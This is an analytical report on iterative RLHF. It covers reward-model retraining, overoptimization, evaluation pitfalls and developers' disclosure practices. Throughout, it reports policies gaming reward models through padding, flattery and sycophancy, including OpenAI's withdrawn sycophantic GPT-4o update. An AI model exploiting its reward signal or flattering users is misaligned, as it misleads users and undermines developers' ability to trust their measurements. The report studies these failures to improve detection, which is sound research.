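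Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard retraining can reinforce the errors that a policy exploits. The policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training ignores this influence. In an artificial task with ten dimensions and a known true reward, they retrained a small neural network as the reward model 4,000 times on a moving window of 50 recent samples. The policy approached the best solution at first, then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger model could substantially improve the results.

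A likely explanation starts from Ackermann and colleagues' point that a limited reward model must make errors somewhere. If it trains only on recent outputs, it may fit those well but become less accurate elsewhere, which gives the policy new errors to exploit. The short window probably made this worse, since pooling the data would have preserved older evidence.

Gauthier and colleagues correct for the policy's influence by adding a term to the reward. In its simplest form, the term is proportional to

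score from the new reward model − score from the previous one

If retraining lowers a response's score from 8 to 6, the method treats 6 as still too high and subtracts a further penalty. The researchers tested a version for pairwise preferences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It beat standard retraining on 242 prompts and lost on 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated labeler's true preferences won 440 to 256. These results show that standard retraining can be improved, but they don't show that it is worse than leaving the reward model alone, because neither test included a policy trained against a fixed reward model. The researchers also retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limited how much it could learn from new labels.

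A repaired reward may also work only for the amount of training it was repaired for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this on control problems instead of language models. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance deteriorated in the glucose simulation when the researchers trained much longer. A developer who refreshes the reward model and then lengthens the next run could have the same problem.

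Short trials can mislead as well. In a follow-up to their study of fixed reward models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, replaced the reward model partway through training. They made eight versions that valued headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before, plus a control that kept the old preferences. They found that a simple calculation could predict the policy's response:

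change in a feature ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

Here κ is a constant fitted to the data. If changing the reward model raised the scores of the longer answers to a prompt the most, the policy will start writing longer answers. The formula explained 82% of the change in the main features after 200 steps, excluding two versions in which length grew uncontrollably. Those two rewarded headers less and summaries more, and 48% and 30% of their responses reached the length limit.

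The same calculation ranked the versions well by their effect on the gap between the original proxy's score and the gold reward, but only for the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking had reversed. A developer who chose between these versions after a brief trial would probably have picked badly. Three more realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their order, so the reversal may be specific to changes that target a few features.

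### How far the simulations carry over

A simulated labeler's preferences are correct by definition. Asghari and colleagues sampled its choices from its predicted probabilities, which imitates people's inconsistency but not their systematic mistakes. If a gold model favored broken web links, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often did, invented links would count as progress. These studies can therefore show whether refreshing keeps a policy close to its labelers' preferences, but not whether those preferences are the right target. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design.

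Wolf and colleagues' experiment is also much smaller than industry ones. Llama 2's largest policy had about 170 times as many parameters, and even its smallest weekly batch contained more than five times as many comparisons. Wolf and colleagues trained their first reward model on only 1,000 labels, and Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed more than that to do much better than chance. The setups differ, but a weak first round would be easy to improve on, which could make refreshing look more useful than it would be for a developer with plenty of data. The experiment also used general, single-turn instructions, so the results may not apply to long conversations, red-teaming or difficult reasoning.

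Policy size may matter less than expected. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though they tried only these two sizes. The quality of the reward model probably matters more. In their formula, the benefit of refreshing is β·d·log k, and β shrinks as reward models grow, so a large developer should gain less from each refresh at a given distance d from the starting policy. But it may also train its policies much farther from that starting point, which would increase the benefit.

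## How many rounds were run, and could the measurements have detected overoptimization?

In simulations, researchers can measure the true reward throughout training. No developer can measure people's preferences that closely, so whether a developer would have noticed overoptimization depends on what it updated in each round and on who or what judged the results.

| Project | Rounds of policy training | Times the reward model was retrained | Cadence | New human labels | Optimization method | Who or what judged progress |
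|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | About 5 | About 5 | Roughly weekly | 22,000 | PPO | Crowdworkers, a held-out reward model, benchmarks |
| Llama 2-Chat | 5 | Unreported | Labels weekly for 14 weeks; policies unreported | 1,418,091 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Its own reward models, a separate one, GPT-4, human raters |
| Llama 3 | 6 | Every round | Unreported | Collected every round; number unreported | Rejection sampling, then DPO | Benchmarks, human raters |
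| Nemotron-4 340B | 1 of DPO, 3 of RPO | None reported | Unreported | None reported after the first 10,000 | DPO, then RPO | Benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo, human annotators |
| Tülu 3 | 1 of DPO, 1 with verifiable rewards | None | Not applicable | None; GPT-4o rated responses | DPO, then PPO | Benchmarks, some scored by models |
| InternLM2 | 3 | After each round | After each PPO run | 20 to 100 pairs per exploit; total unreported | PPO | Researchers' inspection, validation data, benchmarks |
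| MiniMax-M1 | Unreported | Unreported | When responses grew too long | Unreported | Reinforcement learning | Response length, task success |
| Kimi K2 | Continuous | Continuously | Continuous | Unreported | Reinforcement learning | Users' votes on the finished model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Continuous | Continuously | Continuous | "Minimal"; number unreported | Reinforcement learning | Judge's accuracy unreported |

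The figure of about five for Anthropic is an inference from a roughly weekly cycle that lasted about five weeks.

### What a round counts

At Anthropic, a round meant new labels, a new reward model and a new policy. Meta collected 14 batches of labels for Llama 2-Chat but trained only five policies. Each Llama 3 round included reward modeling, fine-tuning and DPO, and at each stage Meta averaged the weights of models from several experiments. Nvidia counted another pass of RPO as an iteration, although it reported no new labels or reward model. The judges for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were repeatedly updated during training, so there is no natural way to count rounds.

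It would be more useful to count how many times a developer labeled the outputs of a policy trained against one reward model and used those labels to build the next reward model. Llama 3's six rounds contain at most five such updates, since the first round had no earlier Llama 3 policy to learn from. The five versions of Llama 2-Chat contain at most four. Nemotron-4 and Tülu 3 report none.

Even this count doesn't measure how much each policy was optimized against its reward model. A developer who stops early in every round could retrain the reward model ten times without ever training a policy long enough to exploit it.

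### What each measurement could have shown

The score from the reward model used in training is the least informative measure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a fixed reward model's score almost always rises, even after the policy has stopped improving. Touvron and colleagues plot the scores of successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, which shift upward as the worst answers disappear. A policy that was exploiting the reward model could produce the same plot.

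These scores are more useful when a developer rescores old policies with a newer reward model. If V2's score drops sharply relative to V1's under a reward model trained on V2's outputs, V2 was probably exploiting the previous reward model. Meta's win rates against ChatGPT may come from a comparison like this, but Touvron and colleagues don't say whether the same reward models scored every version.

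Meta also compared its reward models' scores with ratings from three annotators, who rated responses from 1 to 7. The average score rose with the rating, which Touvron and colleagues took as confirmation that the scores were well calibrated. This is good evidence that the reward models had learned something about quality. But Meta averaged the scores of all responses with the same rating, so the comparison could miss overoptimization, which concerns the responses with the highest scores.

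Suppose 100 responses are rated 3. Ninety of them score 0.30, and the other 10 exploit the reward model and score 0.95. The exploits raise the average score at that rating only from 0.30 to 0.365. But if only 20 good responses score above 0.9, a third of the responses above 0.9 are exploits. Grouping responses by score and averaging their ratings would have exposed them.

A separately trained reward model reveals only the errors that it doesn't share with the one used in training. Suppose training raises the score from the training reward model by four points. One point comes from better responses, two from an error that both models make, and one from an error that only the training model makes. The score from the second model then rises by three points, so comparing the two scores reveals only one of the three points of overestimation.

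Another limitation of Anthropic's version of this test is that Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in their other reinforcement learning runs. A policy that can write only about 25 words has little room to earn reward through padding or elaborate formatting. The agreement between the two reward models up to 150,000 samples is therefore weak evidence about the exploits that developers have reported most often.

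The second reward model also has to distinguish good policies from bad ones well enough to detect a decline. When Bai and colleagues scored policies of seven sizes, larger reward models separated the scores more widely than small ones did.

If newer policies are exploiting quirks of the developer's own reward model, a separate model judge such as GPT-4 should stop favoring them. Meta chose GPT-4 partly because it wasn't subject to Meta's guidelines. But GPT-4 and the reward model may both favor long, polished answers. In Tülu 3, model judges both labeled the training pairs and scored AlpacaEval, so exploiting a weakness common to such judges could have looked like progress.

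Model judges can also be too noisy to detect a moderate decline. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons. If it agreed equally often when comparing Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, and its errors favored neither side, a 10-point fall in people's preference for Llama 2-Chat would lower the model's win rate under GPT-4 by only 10 × (2 × 0.586 − 1), or 1.7 points. With Meta's 584 helpfulness prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about two points. GPT-4 probably agreed with people more often when the responses were clearly different, so the win rate might fall by more than 1.7 points, but a single win rate could still easily miss a real decline.

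Human comparisons come closest to measuring what the reward model is supposed to predict. If a policy is overoptimized, people should stop preferring its newer snapshots while the reward score keeps rising. Bai and colleagues call snapshot comparisons a rigorous but slow and expensive way to study the problem. Testing only the finished model can't show whether people would have preferred an earlier snapshot.

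Human evaluators can also share the reward model's errors, since it learned from human labels. If an answer appeals to labelers for a bad reason, it will probably appeal to evaluators with the same habits or instructions. Anthropic drew its evaluators from the pool of crowdworkers that supplied its labels, in which roughly 20 people had at one stage produced about 80% of the data. Touvron and colleagues warn that their safety evaluation used content standards likely to favor Llama 2-Chat.

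Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, which also affects the result. Suppose a new policy wins 30% of comparisons, loses 20%, and 50% are too close to call. Discarding the close calls gives the new policy a 60% win rate, or a lead of 70 Elo points. Counting each as half a win gives it 55%, or a lead of 35 points. As policies improve and more pairs become close, discarding the close ones can make progress look steadier than it is.

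Elo scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable. The Elo differences between Anthropic's context-distilled models were smaller than those between similar models in its previous project. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but suggest that workers' expectations may also have changed after they used better models.

In red-teaming, people search for failures instead of ranking ordinary answers. Meta retested each new candidate model on prompts that had broken earlier models, and on average the candidate handled about 90% of them safely. This shows that most old failures stayed fixed, but a model could pass this test while developing a new failure.

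Public benchmarks with definite answers share few errors with a reward model, but they mostly don't measure what people prefer. They can show that training damaged a policy's math or knowledge, but flattery, padding and unjustified confidence may not lower any benchmark score. Anthropic's larger RLHF models beat the original language models on every standard knowledge and reasoning benchmark it tested except TriviaQA, even though reward scores in the same project overstated people's preferences.

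A falling benchmark score doesn't prove overoptimization either. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF narrows a model's range of outputs, which can make some tests' rigid answer formats unnatural for it. Some benchmarks also get so close to their limit that they can't measure much further improvement. For example, Llama 2-Chat's rate of toxic responses on ToxiGen fell to almost zero, a score that a policy could also reach by refusing every prompt.

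### Scores with different zeros and scales

Suppose V2 averages 3.0 under the reward model it was trained against, and V3 averages 2.1 under the retrained one. V3 may still be better, because V2 might average only 1.2 under the retrained model. V2's two scores could differ because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary and because retraining may have removed inflated scores.

Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score, which corrects for differences in the models' zero points but not in their scales. They add that they may have used different held-out datasets to calculate the averages for unrelated plots, so readers can't safely compare scores between plots.

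The scale depends partly on how consistent the labels are. Suppose careful labelers prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 10% of their choices are recorded the wrong way round, the observed preference is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of 1.5. Removing the recording errors would widen the gap by 45%, even with the same responses. Llama 2's margin term similarly widened the scale by pushing scores apart.

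A developer can avoid both problems by scoring every policy with the same reward model on the same prompts and reporting how often each policy's response scores higher than another policy's. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change which response scores higher. The result still depends on which reward model is used.

### Accuracy on fresh pairs

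A reward model can improve while its measured accuracy falls. Let c be the probability that a labeler chooses the better response, and q the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labelers', then

measured accuracy = qc + (1 − q)(1 − c)

| | Early pairs | Late pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True gap in reward | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Labeler chooses the better response (c) | 82% | 62% |
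| Reward model orders the pair correctly (q) | 80% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy | 69% | 60% |

The later reward model makes half as many ordering mistakes, but its accuracy is nine points lower. Even a perfect reward model would reach only 62% on the late pairs. Anthropic's lower accuracy on its newer data is therefore compatible with its reward model getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

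Repeated labels help estimate the ceiling on accuracy. If two labelers have the same preferences, make independent mistakes, and are each correct with probability c, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers would then imply an average c of at most about 75%. That estimate is rough, partly because the two groups may have had different preferences, but it shows why an accuracy of 70% could be disappointing or close to the best possible.

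A reward model with high test accuracy can still be exploited. Touvron and colleagues write that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better policy. That is reasonable when the policy's outputs resemble the test data. But if an exploit appears in only 1% of test pairs, a reward model that gets all of them wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy. Optimization can then make the exploit common in the policy's outputs.

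### Was refresh the cause?

Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated retraining resolves overoptimization, postpones it, or leads to a cycle in which it takes different forms. Improvement over a few rounds is consistent with all three. It would also be consistent with the policies never having trained hard enough to overoptimize.

Refreshing the reward model also coincided with more labels, more experienced annotators, harder prompts and new training settings. For Llama 2, Meta used a reward model to score responses to each batch's prompts, and the scores declined over the batches because the prompts got harder. In later Llama 3 rounds, Meta added system prompts that steered the tone and format of the sampled responses. A stronger policy also supplies better responses for fine-tuning, even if the reward model doesn't change.

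These changes made sense for developers who wanted the best possible model, but as a result, comparing one version with the next measures the combined effect of everything that changed.

### The missing comparison

A developer could adapt the experiment outlined for Tülu 3 to use human labelers. One arm would freeze the reward model and the other would retrain it between rounds, with the same number of labels and the same amount of optimization in each. The frozen arm's labels would all compare responses from the starting policy, while the retrained arm's labels would be divided among successive policies.

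Because annotators improve with practice, the same people could label equal numbers of pairs from the starting policy and the newest policy each week, on the same prompts and without knowing which policy produced each pair. At the end, the developer would train the frozen arm's reward model once, on all the labels for the starting policy, and then train a policy against it.

How much training the frozen arm needs to match the refreshed arm's optimization depends on how the refreshed arm starts each round. If every policy restarts from the supervised model, as Anthropic's did, only the final run updates the final policy's weights, so the frozen arm needs one run of the same length. If each policy continues from the last, the frozen arm needs as many steps as all the rounds combined. Either way, the developer should also compare the arms at equal KL divergence, because a corrected reward model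 may simply make the policy change more slowly.

The most informative outcome would be people's preference between the refreshed and frozen arms at several points in training. If refresh works mainly by preventing overoptimization, people should rate the arms similarly at first and prefer the refreshed arm later, when their opinion of the frozen arm stops improving while its reward score keeps rising. If the refreshed arm instead had a constant advantage from the start, that would suggest the fresh labels were simply better training data. Training the last refreshed policy for much longer would show whether refresh had prevented overoptimization or only delayed it.

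Human judgments for this test wouldn't cost much. If the true win rate is 55%, about 780 comparisons without ties give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Five checkpoints would need about 3,900 comparisons, fewer than Anthropic collected in an average week of its online phase. The second set of training labels and the second policy run would cost more.

Anthropic's equal-data comparison came closest, but its second arm mixed rejection sampling with online data, and the two policies trained on different prompts.

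In the same project, Bai and colleagues also tested a fixed reward model. They had the context-distilled model write up to 64 responses and showed crowdworkers the one the reward model scored highest. Workers' ratings were clearly higher when the reward model had more responses to choose from. The researchers very roughly estimated that the online policies performed about as well as the best of 64, or better. The models and data differed too much for a direct comparison, but selection with a single reward model may have achieved a good part of what weekly retraining and PPO did. Choosing from 64 responses is also fairly light optimization, so the experiment did not test the fixed reward model severely.

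Meta retrained the reward model between rounds for both Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3, but did not run a comparison with the reward model held fixed. Nvidia ran roughly the fixed condition alone, since Nemotron-4's three iterations of RPO relied on one reward model. The InternLM2 team had policies from before and after each patch to its reward model but published no comparison of them. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek describe updating their judges but don't report a run in which the judge stayed fixed. Tülu 3 had only one preference round.

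The industry reports lack this control, but some smaller experiments include a version of it. Ziegler and colleagues compared equal numbers of online and offline labels in 2019, and Asghari and colleagues did the same with simulated labels in 2026.

### Agreement between imperfect measures

Developers can reasonably reply that they can recognize progress without a perfect control. Llama 2-Chat did well according to its own reward models, GPT-4 and human raters. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's final models to its earlier ones, and Llama 3 was competitive with strong models on prompts that its modeling teams had never seen. A policy that had only learned to exploit its reward model's errors would probably have failed at least one of these tests.

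This agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the measures are. Suppose a new policy is worse than the old one, and each of three judges has a 30% chance of preferring it anyway. All three will prefer it only 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if the same flaw, such as a bias toward longer answers, causes all their errors. The measures in these reports fall somewhere between these two cases, because they combine people, reward models trained on people's choices, and judges that may have similar preferences.

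Human preference deserves the most weight here. Even evaluators who share some of the labelers' biases can notice repetitive, evasive or obviously wrong answers, which severe overoptimization tends to produce. A clear human preference for a new version over the old one is often enough to justify releasing it. It is also some evidence that the whole procedure, including retraining the reward model, kept overoptimization tolerable, though a frozen reward model might have done the same at the optimization levels these developers used.

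## What do the reports leave out?

Comparing a refreshed reward model with a frozen one would be expensive, but developers already have plenty of evidence on whether refreshing works that costs less to obtain, and they publish little of it. Their newer documents contain even less about reward models than the reports from 2022 to 2024 did, and the most informative failures are the least likely to appear.

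### A checklist for judging refresh

The table shows what each developer's account of preference training includes. "Partly" means the developer gives some relevant information, but not for each round. A dash means the item doesn't apply because the project didn't retrain its reward model or collect new human labels between rounds.

| Project | Why training stopped | Distance moved per round | Reward model accuracy on new outputs, before and after retraining | Failed rounds or methods | Exploits found | Labeler agreement over time | Cost of labels |
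|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Llama 2-Chat | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | None seen | Partly | Partly |
| Llama 3 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | No | No | — | Partly | No | — | Partly |
| Tülu 3 | Yes | Partly | — | Yes | Partly | — | Partly |
| InternLM2 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
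| MiniMax-M1 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Many of the partial marks are generous. Anthropic and Meta get theirs for reward model accuracy because they tested the final reward model, but they give no earlier one for comparison. In the last column, "partly" mostly means that the developer gave the number of labels but not their price. Outside estimates don't fill this gap. Interconnects' cost estimate for Llama 3 covers only the final model and may leave out much of the experimentation behind it.

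Llama 2-Chat's "none seen" differs from a "no" because Meta looked for a divergence between two reward models and reported finding none. Most of the other blanks could mean that the developer found nothing, didn't look, or chose not to say.

### The omissions that matter most

The most serious omission is a comparison of the old and retrained reward models' accuracy on the same new responses. This is the only missing result that would directly test whether retraining corrected anything. If the old model is as accurate as the retrained one, the new labels added little, however good the next policy is.

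The test needs no new labels if the developer has set some comparisons aside, as Meta did with 1,000 from every Llama 2 batch. If two reward models ordered a fifth of those pairs differently and the newer one were right five percentage points more often, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.4 points. The 1,000 pairs would therefore have been more than enough to detect the improvement.

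Reward model accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how far the policy moved. Suppose the old reward model predicts 64% of choices on the newest responses and the retrained one predicts 65%. If the policy moved only 2 nats in KL divergence, there was probably little to correct. If it moved 60 nats, either the old model generalizes surprisingly well or retraining on the new labels failed to fix its errors, and a developer would want to know which before paying for another round. Training software usually tracks KL divergence already when there is a penalty on it, so reporting one figure per round would add only a line to a table.

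The reports also don't explain why developers stopped when they did. We would learn something about the limits of retraining the reward model if a developer stopped because people no longer preferred the newer policy, but not if it stopped to meet a launch date. Interconnects remarked in 2024 that nobody outside the labs knows whether there is a limit to the number of useful rounds. Llama 2-Chat could have stopped at five rounds, and Llama 3 at six, because the gains ran out or because time did.

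A list of exploits would be most useful if it gave the frequency of each one before and after every reward model update. If 8% of responses opened with flattery before retraining and 1% did afterward, that would be good evidence that retraining reduced the flattery, even without a full experiment. Labeler agreement matters mainly because it limits the measured accuracy of any reward model. The price of labels determines whether retraining is a better use of money than a larger reward model, but doesn't affect whether retraining works.

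### What the largest developers say now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best guide to what companies currently disclose. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes it with researchers from other universities. The index scores companies on 100 indicators, one point each, and prints their statements beside the scores. The December 2025 edition covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, all of which now have successors.

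Google comes closest to describing refresh. In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also mentions "Reward Model improvements", for which it generates prompts by having models interact, and says that it trains reward models on "a representative sample of model responses". But it doesn't say there whether the responses came from the newest policy or whether anyone gave them new labels, both of which refresh requires. It also doesn't say how often it improved the reward model.

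Anthropic is vaguer about Claude 4 than it was about its 2022 assistant. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it mentions human feedback, Constitutional AI, the training of selected character traits, and paid workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic therefore still collects human preferences, but it doesn't say whether or when it uses them to retrain any model. The auditors couldn't tell whether Anthropic's earlier papers on RLHF still described its practice, and gave it no points for disclosing training stages, objectives or annotator instructions.

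A report can describe iteration without identifying what changed between versions. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes answered child-related requests in too much detail before establishing the user's intent. Anthropic's evaluators worked with the fine-tuning team, and later snapshots did better. The fix could have been a retrained reward model, a few new example responses, or a different mix of prompts.

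OpenAI's answers about o3, a reasoning model, don't establish that it was trained with a learned reward model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for the sources of new human data, the instructions to annotators, the purpose of synthetic data and the training objectives. OpenAI writes that its o-series models learn through "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", which could use verifiable rewards, learned rewards or both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text used for a later model as a mixture that includes synthetic data and human-generated text, either of which might include preference labels.

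Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4. Meta's announcement of the model didn't mention a reward model. The same article notes that Google released its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took an interest.

None of these statements means that a reward model stayed fixed. Some developers do report keeping one fixed. Lambert and colleagues wrote that they trained the reward model for Tülu 3's PPO comparison only once, and Dong and colleagues kept one preference model throughout. Those reports are evidence of what the developers did, but when Anthropic or Meta, which have both updated reward models before, don't mention the subject, they could be retraining weekly, making occasional repairs, or no longer updating the model at all.

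### What the audit can and can't measure

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. The fall is hard to interpret on its own because the set of companies changed, 55 of the indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores in 2025. OpenAI dropped from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31, though other passages in the report give Meta's 2025 score as 28. The points Meta lost included those for annotator instructions, training stages and training objectives, all of which bear on RLHF.

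Disclosure about training data was especially poor:

| | Points for data acquisition, out of 12 | Points for data properties, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Average of 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

Companies have also become less willing to submit reports for Stanford CRFM's transparency index. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed, compared with 74% a year earlier.

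None of the Index's 100 indicators covers retraining a reward model, so even a perfect score would not show whether a company does it. The Index team wrote a sample answer to show companies what would earn the point for objectives, and it describes RLHF in a single sentence: it "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". A company could copy that sentence whether it retrained its reward model every week or never. Anthropic and OpenAI did not earn the point for objectives, even though this bar is fairly low.

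The averages also leave out two of the developers that have disclosed the most. The Index covers only companies, which excludes the nonprofit Ai2, and Nvidia declined to participate. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half, even though they released the weights of the models that the Index assessed. The weights of a finished policy let people test its behavior, but they don't include the reward models or intermediate policies needed to examine a single round.

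### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic mainly cites competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it says the information is proprietary and withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google puts more weight on security, arguing that detailed reporting about training data could help attackers poison or reconstruct the data, or mount privacy attacks. OpenAI usually gives no reason when it answers "Not disclosed". Some companies that stayed out of the Index gave more mundane explanations, including that their team was too busy.

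Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some things private. Preference data can contain users' conversations, and records of who labeled what could expose individual annotators. A detailed list of exploits might teach people how to get high reward model scores for bad responses, which would matter if a developer also trains on users' feedback. Competition is probably the strongest reason for hiding failed rounds, since a rival who learns that a method failed can avoid trying it.

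But most of the checklist is summary figures. It is hard to see how knowing that a reward model's accuracy rose from 62% to 67% after retraining would help an attacker, or how the KL divergence of round three could identify an annotator. Companies have already shared partial information about other sensitive subjects. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information, still disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn that point. IBM gave the Index a rough budget of $10 million for Granite 3 8B, a small model, including $2 million for post-training and its experiments.

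Anthropic once argued for disclosing much more. When it published the paper on its 2022 assistant, it released the helpfulness comparisons and promised the harmlessness data later. In a section titled "Alignment Data as a Public Good", Bai and colleagues wrote that their work had benefited from public datasets such as OpenAI's summarization comparisons, and hoped that releasing such data could become "a standard practice" for researchers working on safe and beneficial AI.

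Eisenstein and colleagues used Anthropic's published helpfulness data to expose a weakness in Anthropic's test for overoptimization. Meta used the same data to check its reward models for Llama 2. Meta did not release its preference data for Llama 3, so outsiders could not use it for similar checks.

Shared labels are less useful for training than for checking. Lambert writes in Interconnects that companies tie their preference data closely to the model they are improving, and that his former team at Hugging Face failed to transfer such data from one model to another on a small contract. This fits the argument for retraining the reward model between rounds. A rival would therefore gain less from old comparisons than one might expect from their price, which weakens the competitive case for secrecy a little.

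### The failures that nobody publishes

Developers write technical reports about models they release, and they release models that turned out well. If retraining the reward model had ruined a language model in round three and the team had gone back to an older recipe, the report would describe the older recipe. Readers therefore can't learn much from these reports about how often retraining fails.

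A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of refresh projects that end in a good model, and suppose that developers publish half of their successes and 2% of their failures. The share of published reports that describe a success is then

0.5s / [0.5s + 0.02(1 − s)]

Under the assumed publication rates, 99.6% of published projects would be successes if nine projects in ten succeed, and 91% would be if only three in ten do. Seven of the projects in the checklist updated a reward model or judge, and all seven produced a strong model. If developers published everything, seven successes out of seven would be 2,187 times as likely with a 90% success rate as with a 30% one. With selective publication, they are only 1.8 times as likely. The calculation treats the projects as independent, although two come from Meta and the second borrowed from the first.

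Teams also select among candidate policies within a project. Suppose a team trains five candidates in a round, all equal in quality to the previous version. If each candidate's measured win rate against that version has an independent standard error of two percentage points, the best of the five will appear to win 52.3% of the time on average. Unless the team tests the winner again on fresh prompts, the round will look like a small success. Readers could allow for this if the team reported how many candidates it discarded.

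Developers do disclose some failures. Ai2 described several methods that didn't help Tülu 3, Anthropic described policies that it had over-optimized for harmlessness, and Meta admitted that V3 had become worse at rhyming. But each developer had a good model to present by the time it described the problem. In 2025 OpenAI had to explain a failure that users had already seen. It withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic and said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

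Academic work is biased in the other direction. Researchers who propose a fix for overoptimization need a setting in which ordinary training fails, and small reward models, weak KL penalties and very long runs all make failure more likely. Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, retrained a small reward model 4,000 times, which no company is known to do.
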